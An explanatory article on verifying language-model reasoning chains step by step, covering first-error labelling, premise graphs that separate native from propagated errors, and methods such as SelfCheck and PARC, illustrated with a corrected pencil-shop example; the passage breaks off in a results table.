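# Linking reasoning steps to their premises, and separating native errors from propagated ones

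## Why one early mistake makes a reasoning chain hard to check

A chain of thought is the written working that a large language model produces on its way to an answer. It is divided into numbered steps, each usually a sentence, a calculation or a short paragraph. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out that simple rules, such as splitting at every sentence or blank line, can give steps of uneven size, and that some researchers ask a model to draw the boundaries instead.

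People check the steps because a right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions from open Qwen and Llama models, checked by experts with doctoral-level mathematics. Among solutions that reached the right answer to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, 51.8% contained a faulty step, compared with 3.5% for grade-school problems. Those models date from 2024, but newer ones still reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 had an error in the reasoning.

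A verifier is any model or program that checks a reasoning chain. One common kind is the language-model judge, an ordinary language model prompted to assess the reasoning. The prompt may ask it to judge the whole chain, find the first wrong step, or judge one step at a time. The other common kind is the process reward model, which is trained on labelled steps to score each step of a new chain. Developers use those scores to choose the best of many attempts at a problem, or as a reward when they train another model.

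Process reward models and judges both depend on someone deciding what counts as a wrong step. A process reward model learns from these decisions, and researchers need them to test how well a judge performs. Once a chain contains a mistake, it becomes harder to decide whether each later step is wrong.

### A chain with two slips

Take a small word problem. A shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils at $3 a box and sells each pencil at $0.50. Does it make money? A model answers:

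1. The shop has 12 × 8 = 98 pencils.
2. The boxes cost 12 × 3 = $36.
3. The revenue is 98 × 0.50 = $49.
4. The profit is 49 − 36 = $23.
5. The profit is positive, so the shop makes money.

In fact 12 × 8 is 96, so the revenue is $48 and the profit $12. The cost of $36 is right.

Someone who compares each statement with the true values will mark steps 1, 3 and 4 as wrong. The conclusion in step 5 is true, since the shop does make money, so a checker who looked only at that final yes or no would pass the entire chain.

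Someone who instead checks whether each step follows from its premises will also accept step 3, because half of 98 is 49. Only steps 1 and 4 fail this test. Step 4 fails regardless of the mistake in step 1, because 49 − 36 is 13.

A third person might want to know where the trouble started, and would name only step 1. A bookkeeper who compared the chain with the till would notice the wrong revenue in step 3, although the miscount is in step 1. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) treats this gap between the first visible inconsistency and its source as the central difficulty in locating errors. But the earliest mistake is not necessarily the most important. The stated profit is $11 too high, of which $1 comes from the miscounted pencils and $10 from the bad subtraction.

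These people have all read the chain correctly, but they are using different standards, as do researchers. Lee and Hockenmaier separate groundedness (whether a step is true to the question and any supplied evidence) from validity (whether the step contains no error of reasoning), and find that researchers use "valid" in two ways. In work on factual and commonsense questions, it tends to mean that a step follows from the earlier ones, or at least does not contradict them. In mathematics, it often means that the calculation is correct. The difference hardly matters while every earlier step is right, but it determines how steps after a mistake are labeled. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) observes that earlier work on step labels had no formal definition of a correct step.

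### Stopping at the first error

Researchers have usually avoided the question. The best-known collection of step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 model-written solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, but in the phase that produced about 95% of the data, they stopped at the first step they marked negative. The result is a first-error label, which identifies the earliest wrong step and gives no information about the steps after it.

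Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for labelling steps only up to the first mistake. First, they wanted a fair comparison between feedback on steps and feedback on final answers. When a solution is wrong, both kinds of feedback reveal that, and the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Labels on later steps would have given the step-based method a larger advantage in information. Second, without an answer key, finding out that a solution is wrong amounts to finding its first mistake, so a labeller who stops there has done no extra work.

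The choice also suits their process reward model, which rates a solution by the probability that every step is correct. They compute this by multiplying the step probabilities, so one step with a probability near zero brings the product near zero, whatever comes after it. Finding the first mistake is therefore nearly enough for picking the best of a thousand attempts.

Zheng and colleagues kept the convention for ProcessBench, where a verifier must return the position of the earliest error or report that there is none. Their reason is that after the first error, the correctness of a step becomes "ambiguous or debatable". For example, if a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, later steps may be valid algebra but still use the wrong number.

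In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) removed more. They wanted to use a map of the model's internal computation to predict whether a step is right, and they needed clean labels for training, so they deleted everything after the first wrong step in each chain.

Some researchers keep the steps after the first mistake and label them too. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then labelled every step before it correct and every step from there on incorrect. These labels show exactly whether the working so far is free of mistakes, and are misleading only if read as judgements of individual steps. The 2024 paper on sequential Monte Carlo adopts the same rule for its proof, while acknowledging that a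 later step does not necessarily depend on all the steps before it.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of recent Olympiad mathematics, labels every step and takes a "strict view", counting a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or derives from one. Schoolteachers often "carry the error forward" instead, so a pupil who makes an early mistake still earns marks for correct work on the wrong number. *Hard2Verify* rejects that practice because only a fully correct solution gets full points in a competition.

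Here is what each rule does to the pencil chain.

| Rule | Used by | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label up to the first error | Lightman and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues | wrong | no label | no label | no label | no label |
| Delete what follows the first error | Zhao and colleagues | wrong | deleted | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| Everything from the first error on is wrong | Uesato and colleagues | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
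| A step is wrong if it errs or builds on an error | *Hard2Verify* | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |

There is a decent case for stopping early, and the best evidence is Zhao and colleagues' own labelling. Four of them labelled about 700 steps from 100 solutions, with at least two people on every step. They agreed 87.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.42, though it can run low when one label is rare, as "incorrect" was here. The great majority of disagreements, both among the humans and between the humans and a language-model judge, fell on steps that came after an initial error. The problems were sums with single-digit numbers and expressions built from True and False, which are too easy to explain the disagreements, so the labellers were most likely answering different questions about the same step.

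First-error labels aren't easy to produce either. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators agreed in 93.0% of pairwise comparisons on whether the final answer was right and in 85.9% on whether a solution contained any error, but in only 43.4% on the exact step. Yeadon and colleagues still chose to record the first false step, reasoning that picking the step most responsible for the answer would require a second, less reliable judgement. ProcessBench's experts had similar trouble. The first three readers agreed outright on just under half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that made it into the benchmark, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions during annotation, mostly because the annotators didn't agree. Still, a first-error label has a definite meaning, unlike an unexplained "wrong" on step 3.

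A first-error label leaves out everything after the first mistake. Step 4 of the pencil chain contains a second, independent mistake that is ten times as large, and the label doesn't show it. Step 2 is correct and doesn't depend on the pencil count, but it also goes unlabeled because the model happened to write it second. If the model had worked out the cost first, the same calculation would have been labeled "correct". The two rules that do label later steps have other problems. Uesato and colleagues' rule would label step 2 wrong. The strict rule of *Hard2Verify* labels step 2 correct but gives steps 3 and 4 the same label, even though step 3 does correct arithmetic on a wrong number and step 4 gets the arithmetic itself wrong.

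This matters because first errors often come early. In ProcessBench, a large share of them fall within the first four steps for grade-school problems and for MATH, a set of competition questions. For the two Olympiad-level sets, where faulty solutions average nearly nine steps, a large share fall between the second and sixth steps. Many faulty chains are therefore unlabeled for a good part of their length, and a process reward model trained on such data has few if any examples of reasoning that continues past a mistake.

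How much this matters depends on the task. Finding the first error is usually enough to rank finished solutions, but not to repair one. Someone who corrects the 98 to 96 and carries the change through, but trusts the other steps, gets a profit of $22, which still includes the ten-dollar error. Another option is to discard everything after step 1, have the model rewrite it, and check again, but this takes one round per mistake, and each round discards correct work such as step 2.

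### Judging a step by what it uses

We can get past this problem by looking at which earlier information each step uses, instead of treating the chain of thought as a simple list. Steps 1 and 2 use only the question. Step 3 uses the pencil count from step 1 and the selling price from the question. Step 4 uses the cost from step 2 and the revenue from step 3, and step 5 uses only the profit from step 4. A premise of a step is any earlier step, or part of the question, that the step directly relies on.

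*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) presents a method built on these links. The method first finds the premises of each step. It then judges the step against those premises, taking them as given for the moment, so for step 4 it checks only whether 49 − 36 makes 23. Last, it follows the links to identify which steps depend on a step that failed. The miscount in step 1 affects step 3 and, through it, steps 4 and 5, but not step 2, because no link connects it to step 1.

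Faulty steps then fall into two kinds. A native error is a mistake in the step itself, such as a wrong calculation or an inference that the premises do not support. A propagated error, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an accumulation error, is a step that follows correctly from its premises when at least one of them is wrong. For instance, the count of 98 pencils is a native error, and the revenue of $49 is a propagated one. A step is fully correct only if it contains no mistake and its premises are also correct. Whether step 3 is wrong is then no longer a matter of taste, because the label records each of these conditions separately.

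*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, also labels steps after the first error. It marks a later step incorrect if the step adopts an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument, and it gives that step the same error type as the original mistake. If a model wrongly reports a dog's bark and then picks an answer because of it, the second step counts as a propagated error about what is in the recording rather than a logical error. A later step that only restates or organises earlier content can still count as correct. The annotator therefore has to decide whether a step uses the earlier error or only repeats it, which already requires judging how the steps depend on each other.

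Chains of thought rarely make such dependencies explicit. Step 4 contains the number 36 with no note of where it came from. A human reader links it to step 2 without thinking, but a person or a model must identify the premises of step 4 before a verifier can judge the step on those premises alone.

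## What counts as a premise of a step

Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step by two conditions. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the steps, with the question as step 0. The premises of a step sᵢ are a set Pᵢ of earlier steps that satisfies:

- Verifiability: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1. The steps in Pᵢ are enough, on their own, to check sᵢ.
- Minimality: F(sᵢ | Pᵢ ∖ {sⱼ}) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ. Without any one of them, the check fails for lack of information.

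The function F takes a step and a set of premises, and returns 1 if those premises are enough to check the step and 0 otherwise. Nobody has a formula for F, so a person or a language model reads the text and judges which earlier steps the new one directly relies on.

In this notation, the links already traced in the pencil chain are P₁ = P₂ = {question}, P₃ = {question, s₁}, P₄ = {s₂, s₃} and P₅ = {s₄}. Drawing an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it turns these sets into a premise graph with seven arrows. The graph is directed and acyclic, since a step can only use what came before it and so every arrow runs forward. The longest path goes from the question through steps 1, 3, 4 and 5.

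Real chains are about as narrow. Across 1,370 graphs of mathematical reasoning, Mukherjee and colleagues report an average of 7.30 steps and an average longest path of 6.02. Even very long chains have few links per step. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped the output of five models on mathematics, science and argumentation. Average graph size ranged from about 29 to 456 nodes, but the average number of incoming links per node stayed between 1.3 and 2.0.

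Step 4 also depends on step 1, but only through step 3. Once we take the $49 as given, the pencil count adds nothing to the check of 49 − 36, so minimality excludes it. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked about one pair of steps at a time, the model often marked such indirect dependencies as premises. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) explicitly rules them out in its extraction prompt, which specifies direct dependencies and "not transitive ones". An extra arrow from step 1 to step 4 wouldn't change which steps are downstream of the miscount, since a path already connects the two, but it would bring the pencil count back into the check of step 4, where it is only a distraction.

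### How much work the checker may do

The definition needs a limit that the formulas don't contain. A good solver can tell that step 3 is wrong from the question alone, because 12 boxes of 8 pencils at $0.50 bring in $48, not $49. If the definition allows this kind of check, the question alone satisfies both conditions for every step, and the graph becomes a star with the question in the middle. Step 3 also changes from a propagated error to a native one, because its only premise is now the question, which is correct.

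The distinction between native and propagated errors depends on keeping the check short. The checker can make roughly one inference from the premises, but it must not solve the problem again. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) builds in this restriction by requiring that a step be "locally derivable" from its premises, although its definition doesn't limit how long a local derivation can be.

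The word "derivable" causes a different problem, because no premises make 49 − 36 = 23 derivable. If F meant that the premises entail the step, step 4 would have no premises, and a verifier would have nothing to check it against. Liu and colleagues' definition, read strictly, has this consequence, even though they also analyse chains that end in wrong answers. F has to mean that the premises are enough to settle whether the step is right. Steps 2 and 3 are enough to show that step 4 is wrong.

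"Settle" needs care, because F must cover everything the step claims, including that $49 is the revenue and $36 the cost. Someone who checked only the arithmetic could see that 49 − 36 is not 23 without looking at another step, and would need no premises.

Some claims can't be settled from earlier text. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between claims that don't follow and claims that are provably false. If we know from a passage only that Sarah put on her running shoes and stretched, "Sarah lives in Philadelphia" doesn't follow, but nothing shows it to be false. Such a step has no premises on either reading of F. A verifier can still fault it as an unsupported assertion, which Mukherjee and colleagues count as a native error.

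Entailment works better as a definition when every step is correct by design. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier form of the same structure in EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 trees that explain the right answers to grade-school science questions. The root of each tree is the answer, written as a statement. The leaves are known facts, and each node above them must follow from its immediate children. For example, a reflective object reflects light and a mirror is a reflective object, so a mirror reflects light.

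The annotators built these trees to justify answers they already knew were right, whereas a premise graph has to represent whatever the model wrote, including its mistakes. In a tree, each intermediate conclusion supports only one later conclusion, but in a chain of thought, several later steps may use the same number, such as the pencil count.

### Where one step ends

Dalvi and colleagues also asked for a single inference per step, but models don't keep to this. Suppose the pencil chain began with the cost and then combined steps 1, 3 and 4: "There are 12 × 8 = 98 pencils, which bring in $49, and after the $36 for the boxes that leaves $23." The premises of this combined step are the question and the cost. The links from count to revenue and from revenue to profit are now inside the step, so the graph doesn't show them. The two native errors are recorded as one faulty step, and the propagated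 error in the revenue is not recorded at all.

Mukherjee and colleagues accept this. They tell the annotating model not to split a step even if it contains several calculations, so their graphs keep the chain's existing divisions. Lee and colleagues divide the chain more finely, sometimes within a sentence. They would split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two, because the first half is a result and the second is a plan.

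*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, does not allow a substitution or a single calculation to be its own node. This rule suits the goal of cutting redundant reflection, but it would hide the slips in the pencil chain. In the work of You and colleagues, a step can be anything from an atomic statement to an entire proof, depending on the subject matter. Counts of native and propagated errors from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the steps are of similar size.

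Some sentences make no checkable claim, such as "Let me find the revenue first." *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reuses the premise instructions of Mukherjee and colleagues almost word for word, but it looks for premises only for verifiable steps, and only verifiable steps can be premises. Lee and colleagues argue that a graph of logical links is limited because it cannot represent planning or self-checking, which reasoning models do a lot. Their scheme has 8 types of node and 14 types of link.

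### Two sets of premises for one step

Suppose the model had added "Each box costs $3 and brings in 8 × 0.50 = $4" before concluding only "So the shop makes money." A reader can check the conclusion from either the total profit in step 4 or the margin on each box. Either step is enough alone, so each forms a minimal set. Mukherjee and colleagues write of "the necessary and sufficient subset" of earlier steps, but this example has two such sets, and neither step is strictly necessary.

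The choice of premise affects the label, because the conclusion counts as a propagated error if it rests on the wrong profit in step 4 but is fully correct if it rests on the margin per box. This ambiguity can arise only when the step's statement is true, since a false statement can't follow from premises that are all true. If a wrong number was validly derived, every set of premises it follows from must contain an error. The ambiguity is more likely with yes-or-no conclusions, because faulty working can reach the right answer by luck.

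Liu and colleagues handle this in their notation by considering all the minimal sets and taking one of them as the premises. Dalvi and colleagues needed a single right answer for automatic scoring, so they counted only the annotators' tree and its valid reorderings as correct. In their hardest task, where a model picks facts from a large collection, they removed sentences similar to those in the tree to make a rival tree less likely, though they concede that this isn't foolproof. When the model writes the same claim twice, Lee and colleagues can keep both routes by joining the two independent derivations with a "support" link.

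Ordinary mathematical working may not leave much choice of premises. When Liu and colleagues had three different models extract the premise links from the same solutions, the results overlapped closely, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95. However, the models may simply tend to pick the same premises when several choices would work.

### Unstated premises and miscopied ones

Step 3 needs a price, a pencil count and the rule that revenue is price times quantity. Step 5 needs the common knowledge that a positive profit means making money. Neither the rule nor this common knowledge appears in the chain. Mukherjee and colleagues put mathematical principles into step 0 with the question. This keeps the graph small, but an arrow from step 0 may then stand for a number in the question, a rule of arithmetic or both.

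*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) gives each fact in a grade-school problem its own node, so the graph shows which facts a step uses. Dalvi and colleagues went furthest, aiming to write out all the knowledge a young child would need. Lee and colleagues use a "Fact" label for laws, definitions and constants that the model states from memory, so the label covers only knowledge the model writes down.

Whether the model writes a rule down can determine which step contains the native error. If it writes "The triangle has base 6 and height 4, so its area is 24", that step contains a native error because it doesn't halve the product. If it makes the same mistake but first writes "The area of a triangle is base times height" and then "So the area is 24", the native error is in the first sentence and the calculation is a propagated error.

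A step may also copy its premise incorrectly. If step 3 read "89 × 0.50 = $44.50", with the digits of 98 swapped, it would still rely on step 1, and comparing the two steps would reveal the mistake. In their annotation instructions, Mukherjee and colleagues classify using a wrong value for a variable as a logical inconsistency, one of their two main kinds of native error. If step 3 copies 98 correctly, its error is propagated, because the 98 in step 1 is already wrong.

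You et al. call a miscopied value "ungrounded" and distinguish it from an invalid derivation. In their example, the problem gives x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and one step copies the fraction as 3/5. The next step derives 5x = 9x − 20, but the miscopied equation gives 5x = 9x − 21. The last step solves 5x = 9x − 20 correctly and gets x = 5. The first two steps contain native errors of different kinds, and the third contains a propagated error.

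A misquotation that happens to be right is harder to classify, because we can't tell from the text alone which premise the model used. Suppose step 3 read "96 × 0.50 = $48" after step 1 had given the number of pencils as 98. If step 1 is the premise, step 3 misquotes it and contains a native error, even though the revenue is right. If the model recounted from the question without saying so, the question is the premise and step 3 is correct.

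### What a step needs and what the model used

A premise graph built from text records what a reader needs to check a step (logical dependence). This can differ from the earlier text that affected what the model went on to write (causal dependence).

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether a target sentence causally depended on an earlier one. They removed the earlier sentence, kept the others and had the model write the target again. If the target's meaning changed, it depended causally on the deleted sentence. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four earlier candidate sentences stated the 60 metres, but the one that influenced the target was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

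The result is understandable because the question also gives the 60 metres, so deleting one mention left another in place. Deleting the remark about breaking the problem down changed the model's plan, and it began a sentence about what it should find first. The deletion test counts both a change of plan and the loss of a needed fact as dependence.

Levy and colleagues then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four candidates in 50 such questions. The chains came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 working on grade-school problems. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so they evidently can't identify causal influence by reading a chain. The experiment doesn't show that they would misidentify logical premises, because nobody asked them to find any.

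In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure causal influence inside the model. A model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. They block attention to one sentence and record how much the model's predictions for later sentences change. Lee and colleagues compared such scores with their own text-based links on competition problems solved by QwQ-32B. The scores predicted the links better than random guessing, but no better than choosing the nearest earlier steps.

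Liu and colleagues found a closer match with another measure. For each step, they compared the model's word-by-word predictions with all earlier steps in view, with only the premises, and with no earlier steps. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 18% to 20% of the dependence on earlier steps was on steps other than the premises in mathematics, and 26% in questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia. The share for MATH was about 28% when the model wrote without a prescribed step format. These figures may be too low, because any information that appears in both the premises and other steps counts as coming from the premises.

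The gap matters little for checking a chain, because whether an argument holds doesn't depend on how its writer arrived at it. It matters more for repair. Someone who corrects step 1 to 96 pencils and has the model continue from there is relying on causal dependence, and the arrow from step 1 to step 3 doesn't guarantee that the model will use the new number.

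## How the premises of each step are found

A model can list the premises of each step as it writes, or a later pass over the finished text can recover them. Listing them during writing takes almost no extra work, but it only helps with chains written this way.

### Premises written into the chain

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had GPT-3.5 write solutions in a format they call Natural Program. Their prompt contains one solved example and tells the model to start by rewriting the question as numbered statements. Each reasoning step then takes the next number and cites the statements it uses. The pencil chain would come out roughly like this:

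- #1. The shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils at $3 a box.
- #2. It sells each pencil at $0.50.
- #3. Does it make money?
- #4. (by #1) The shop has 12 × 8 = 98 pencils.
- #5. (by #1) The boxes cost 12 × 3 = $36.
- #6. (by #2 #4) The revenue is 98 × 0.50 = $49.
- #7. (by #5 #6) The profit is 49 − 36 = $23.
- #8. (by #3 #7) The profit is positive, so the shop makes money.

A short program can read the links from this text without another model call. The facts in the question are numbered too, so we can see that the revenue uses the selling price but not the price of a box. The weakness is that each step is checked against the model's restatement of the question, not the original. If #2 misstated the price as $0.05, steps built on it could still pass.

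Ling and colleagues check each step by giving the model the full text of the cited statements, the step itself, one solved example, and an instruction to double-check the reasoning and finish with "yes" or "no". By default, they run each check three times and take the majority verdict. A chain passes only if every step passes. They generate ten chains per question and choose the most common answer among the chains that pass. With five-step chains, this requires 150 checking calls per question.

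Repeated voting makes little difference. On AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems, going from one vote to ten raised the share of valid chains accepted from 86% to 92% and the share of faulty chains caught from 38% to 40%.

Ling and colleagues also ran the step-by-step check using every earlier statement instead of only the cited ones. For each type of problem, they used 50 examples that human annotators had judged valid and 50 that they had judged faulty. Accuracy is the average over the two groups, so guessing scores 50%.

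| Problems | Every earlier statement | Cited premises only |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 60% | 84% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 61% | 67% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 57% | 73% |
| AddSub | 60% | 68% |
| Date (calendar calculations) | 51% | 73% |
| Last Letters (joining the last letters of words) | 51% | 51% |
| Average | 57% | 69% |

Most of the gain came from accepting more valid chains. The share of valid chains that passed rose from 66% to 85%, while the share of faulty ones caught rose only from 48% to 54%. On AQuA and Date, the narrower check caught fewer faulty chains. There was no gain on Last Letters, presumably because each step depends on all the earlier ones, which leaves nothing to remove.

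The solved example mattered about as much as the filter. Without an example, the check with cited premises averaged 53%, worse than the check with every statement and an example.

The model itself cites the premises for each step, and some of its citations are wrong. In one GSM8K problem, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the statement about April. The verifier rejected the step because the 0.81 had no source. Ling and colleagues count this as a reasoning error that their method rightly caught, but it is a false alarm for anyone who only wants to know whether 0.46 follows from the question.

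The method often rejected chains with right answers. In the 8.4% of GSM8K problems where the vote between answers was close, it discarded 46.2% of the chains that reached the right answer and 40.6% of those that reached a wrong one. The paper reports that about three quarters of the discarded right-answer chains did contain faulty reasoning, so most of these rejections were justified. The filter still slightly lowered final-answer accuracy.

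### Asking what a step relies on

Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, dropped the special format, so their method can check any solution that comes in steps. It makes four separate model calls for each step:

1. Target extraction: the model reads the question and the solution up to this step, and describes in one sentence what the step does.
2. Information collection: the model picks out the sentences of the question and the earlier steps that the step directly follows from.
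3. Regeneration: the model tries to reach the same target from the collected information alone, without seeing the original step.
4. Comparison: the model judges whether the new result supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

The information collection call finds the premises. Its prompt lists each sentence of the question and each earlier step with a number. The model replies in ordinary prose, and a pattern-matching script extracts the premise numbers from the reply.

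In the worked example, the task is to find the area inside the curve of complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. Steps 0 to 4 correctly reach 6x = x² + y². Step 5 completes the square incorrectly and gets (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4. Information collection returns only step 4 as the premise of step 5. From that equation alone, the model derives a circle with centre (3, 0) and radius 3, which contradicts step 5. Steps 6 and 7 are propagated errors, because they use the wrong equation to get a radius of 3/2 and an area of 9π/4 instead of 9π.

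Miao and colleagues turn the verdicts into a confidence score for the whole solution:

w = 2σ(−c − 0.3u), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here c is the number of contradicted steps and u is the number of steps whose comparison result was "not directly related". A solution with no failed checks scores 1, one contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, and two lower it to 0.24. Each check assumes the earlier steps are correct, so if every check works as intended, propagated errors don't lower the score.

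On 100 questions from MathQA, a multiple-choice set, GPT-3.5 was 55.0% accurate when it checked the whole solution in one call, and 57.2% when it checked each step in a separate call with all the earlier text. Collecting the premises first and then asking directly for errors raised accuracy to 63.1%, and the full method reached 66.7%. Collecting premises seems to account for most of the improvement over checking each step in a single call, although the prompts also differ in how they describe the errors to look for. These figures measure the accuracy of the final verdict on a solution, not how often the model chose the right premises.

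### One call per step or one per pair

Mukherjee and colleagues treat premise finding as a task of its own and score it separately. They tried two versions of the task.

In aggregative mapping, one call to the model returns all the premises of one step, so a chain of n steps takes n calls. The model receives the question as step 0, the solution so far, the next step and a plain-language definition of a premise. Its reply has one line per premise, giving the premise's step number and why it is necessary. For step 4 of the pencil chain, the reply should list steps 2 and 3.

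In dyadic mapping, the model decides in each call whether one earlier step is a valid premise of a later one. The later step's premises are all the steps that get a yes. A chain of n steps takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or n(n + 1)/2 if the question is also a candidate. With the question included, the five-step pencil chain needs 15 calls instead of 5.

The extra calls might seem to buy a more careful judgement of each step, but the pairwise question doesn't match the definition of a premise. Mukherjee and colleagues write the dyadic premises of sₖ as every earlier step sᵢ for which F(sₖ | sᵢ) = 1, meaning that sᵢ alone is enough to check sₖ. For step 4, neither the cost nor the revenue is enough alone:

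F(s₄ | {s₂}) = 0, F(s₄ | {s₃}) = 0, but F(s₄ | {s₂, s₃}) = 1.

Read literally, the rule gives step 4 no premises. To answer sensibly, the model has to replace "is this enough?" with a looser test, such as "does this contribute?" But the pencil count in step 1 also contributes to the profit, through the revenue. A model that considers all the candidates together can detect that step 3 already accounts for the count, but one that considers step 1 separately has less basis for excluding it. That would explain why answers to the pairwise question so often included indirect dependencies.

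Pairwise answers also don't show whether premises are needed together or are each enough alone. "So the shop makes money" might follow from either the total profit or the margin per box, while step 4 needs both the cost and the revenue, but in each case the answer is yes for both premises. Liu and colleagues avoid this by defining the graph as a directed hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several steps. A single arrow from {s₂, s₃} to s₄ records that s₄ needs both.

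Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K problems. Dyadic mapping had a lower F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) in every case.

| Model and method | Right final answer | Wrong final answer | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggregative | 91.5 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o, dyadic | 85.6 | 78.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, aggregative | 79.6 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, dyadic | 78.7 | 67.7 | 54.6 |

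On chains with the right answer, GPT-4o's dyadic mapping found 99% of the true premises, but its precision fell from 89% to 75%. Indirect dependencies explain that result, but not why the gap grows when chains contain mistakes. With inserted errors, GPT-4o's dyadic recall was only 79%, so it was also missing real premises. One plausible reason is that no earlier step supports a false claim. A model given "49 − 36 = 23" and "the boxes cost $36" may answer that the cost is not a valid premise of the subtraction, because the subtraction is wrong.

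Pairwise labelling is still in use. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a pipeline in which Llama 3.1 8B gives every ordered pair of steps a dependency type and a strength from 0 to 10. A graded score fits better than a yes-or-no label when one step contributes to another but isn't sufficient for it. However, the number of model calls still grows with the square of the number of steps.

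At the other extreme, one model call can find the premises of every step in the chain. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* uses a prompt for this in which the model gives each premise a confidence between 0 and 1 and omits links below 0.3. Raising that threshold would give fewer but more reliable links.

| Method | What the model receives | What it returns | Calls for n steps | n = 5 | n = 456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
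| Natural Program | the question and a solved example | a chain with citations | none beyond writing the chain | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-chain extraction | the question and the full chain | the premises of every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SelfCheck, information collection only | the question, the earlier steps and one step | the premises of that step | n | 5 | 456 |
| Aggregative mapping | the question, the earlier steps and one step | the premises of that step, with reasons | n | 5 | 456 |
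| Dyadic mapping | one pair of steps | yes or no | n(n + 1)/2 | 15 | 104,196 |

The last column gives the average number of steps in QwQ-32B's reasoning on a set of competition problems, using Lee and colleagues' division into steps. Asking about every pair of steps is impractical at that length.

### How PERL was built

The scores for both kinds of mapping come from PERL, the dataset that Mukherjee and colleagues published with PARC. Its problems come from GSM8K, MATH, Orca-Math (a set of 200,000 synthetic word problems) and MetaMathQA. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a step-by-step solution to each problem. From each source, the researchers then sampled about 50 solutions with a correct final answer and about 50 with an incorrect one.

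GPT-4o then inserted mathematical or logical errors into correct solutions and adjusted the later steps to match. Earlier datasets had often changed one step and left the rest alone, which produces a chain that contradicts itself. For instance, if we changed 96 pencils to 98 but left the revenue at $48, the revenue would look like the mistake.

Of the 607 resulting chains, 203 have right answers, 214 have wrong answers and 190 have inserted errors. The first group is defined only by the final answer, so some of its chains may contain faulty reasoning.

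The reference labels come from o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It read each full solution and listed the premises of every step, then labelled the steps with error types in a separate pass.

| Label | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,134 | 58.6% |
| Mathematical error (native) | 321 | 8.8% |
| Logical inconsistency (native) | 443 | 12.2% |
| Accumulation error (propagated) | 741 | 20.4% |

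There are 764 native errors, slightly more than the number of propagated errors. If they all fall in the 404 chains with wrong answers or inserted errors, those chains average 1.9 native errors each. Labeling only the first error in each chain would then miss nearly half of the native errors and all of the propagated ones.

Two authors reviewed about 10% of the data by hand and disagreed with o1-preview's premises in 4 of 71 samples and with its error labels in 5. A tenth of PERL is about 60 chains, so each sample is presumably a whole chain. The premise disagreement rate is 5.6%, but with so few samples the true rate could be from about 2% to 14%. Where the premises were wrong, o1-preview had usually listed too many.

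### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a model's proposed links that are also in the reference labels. Recall is the share of the reference links that the model finds. These are the percentages for aggregative mapping on two of the four sources.

| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 |
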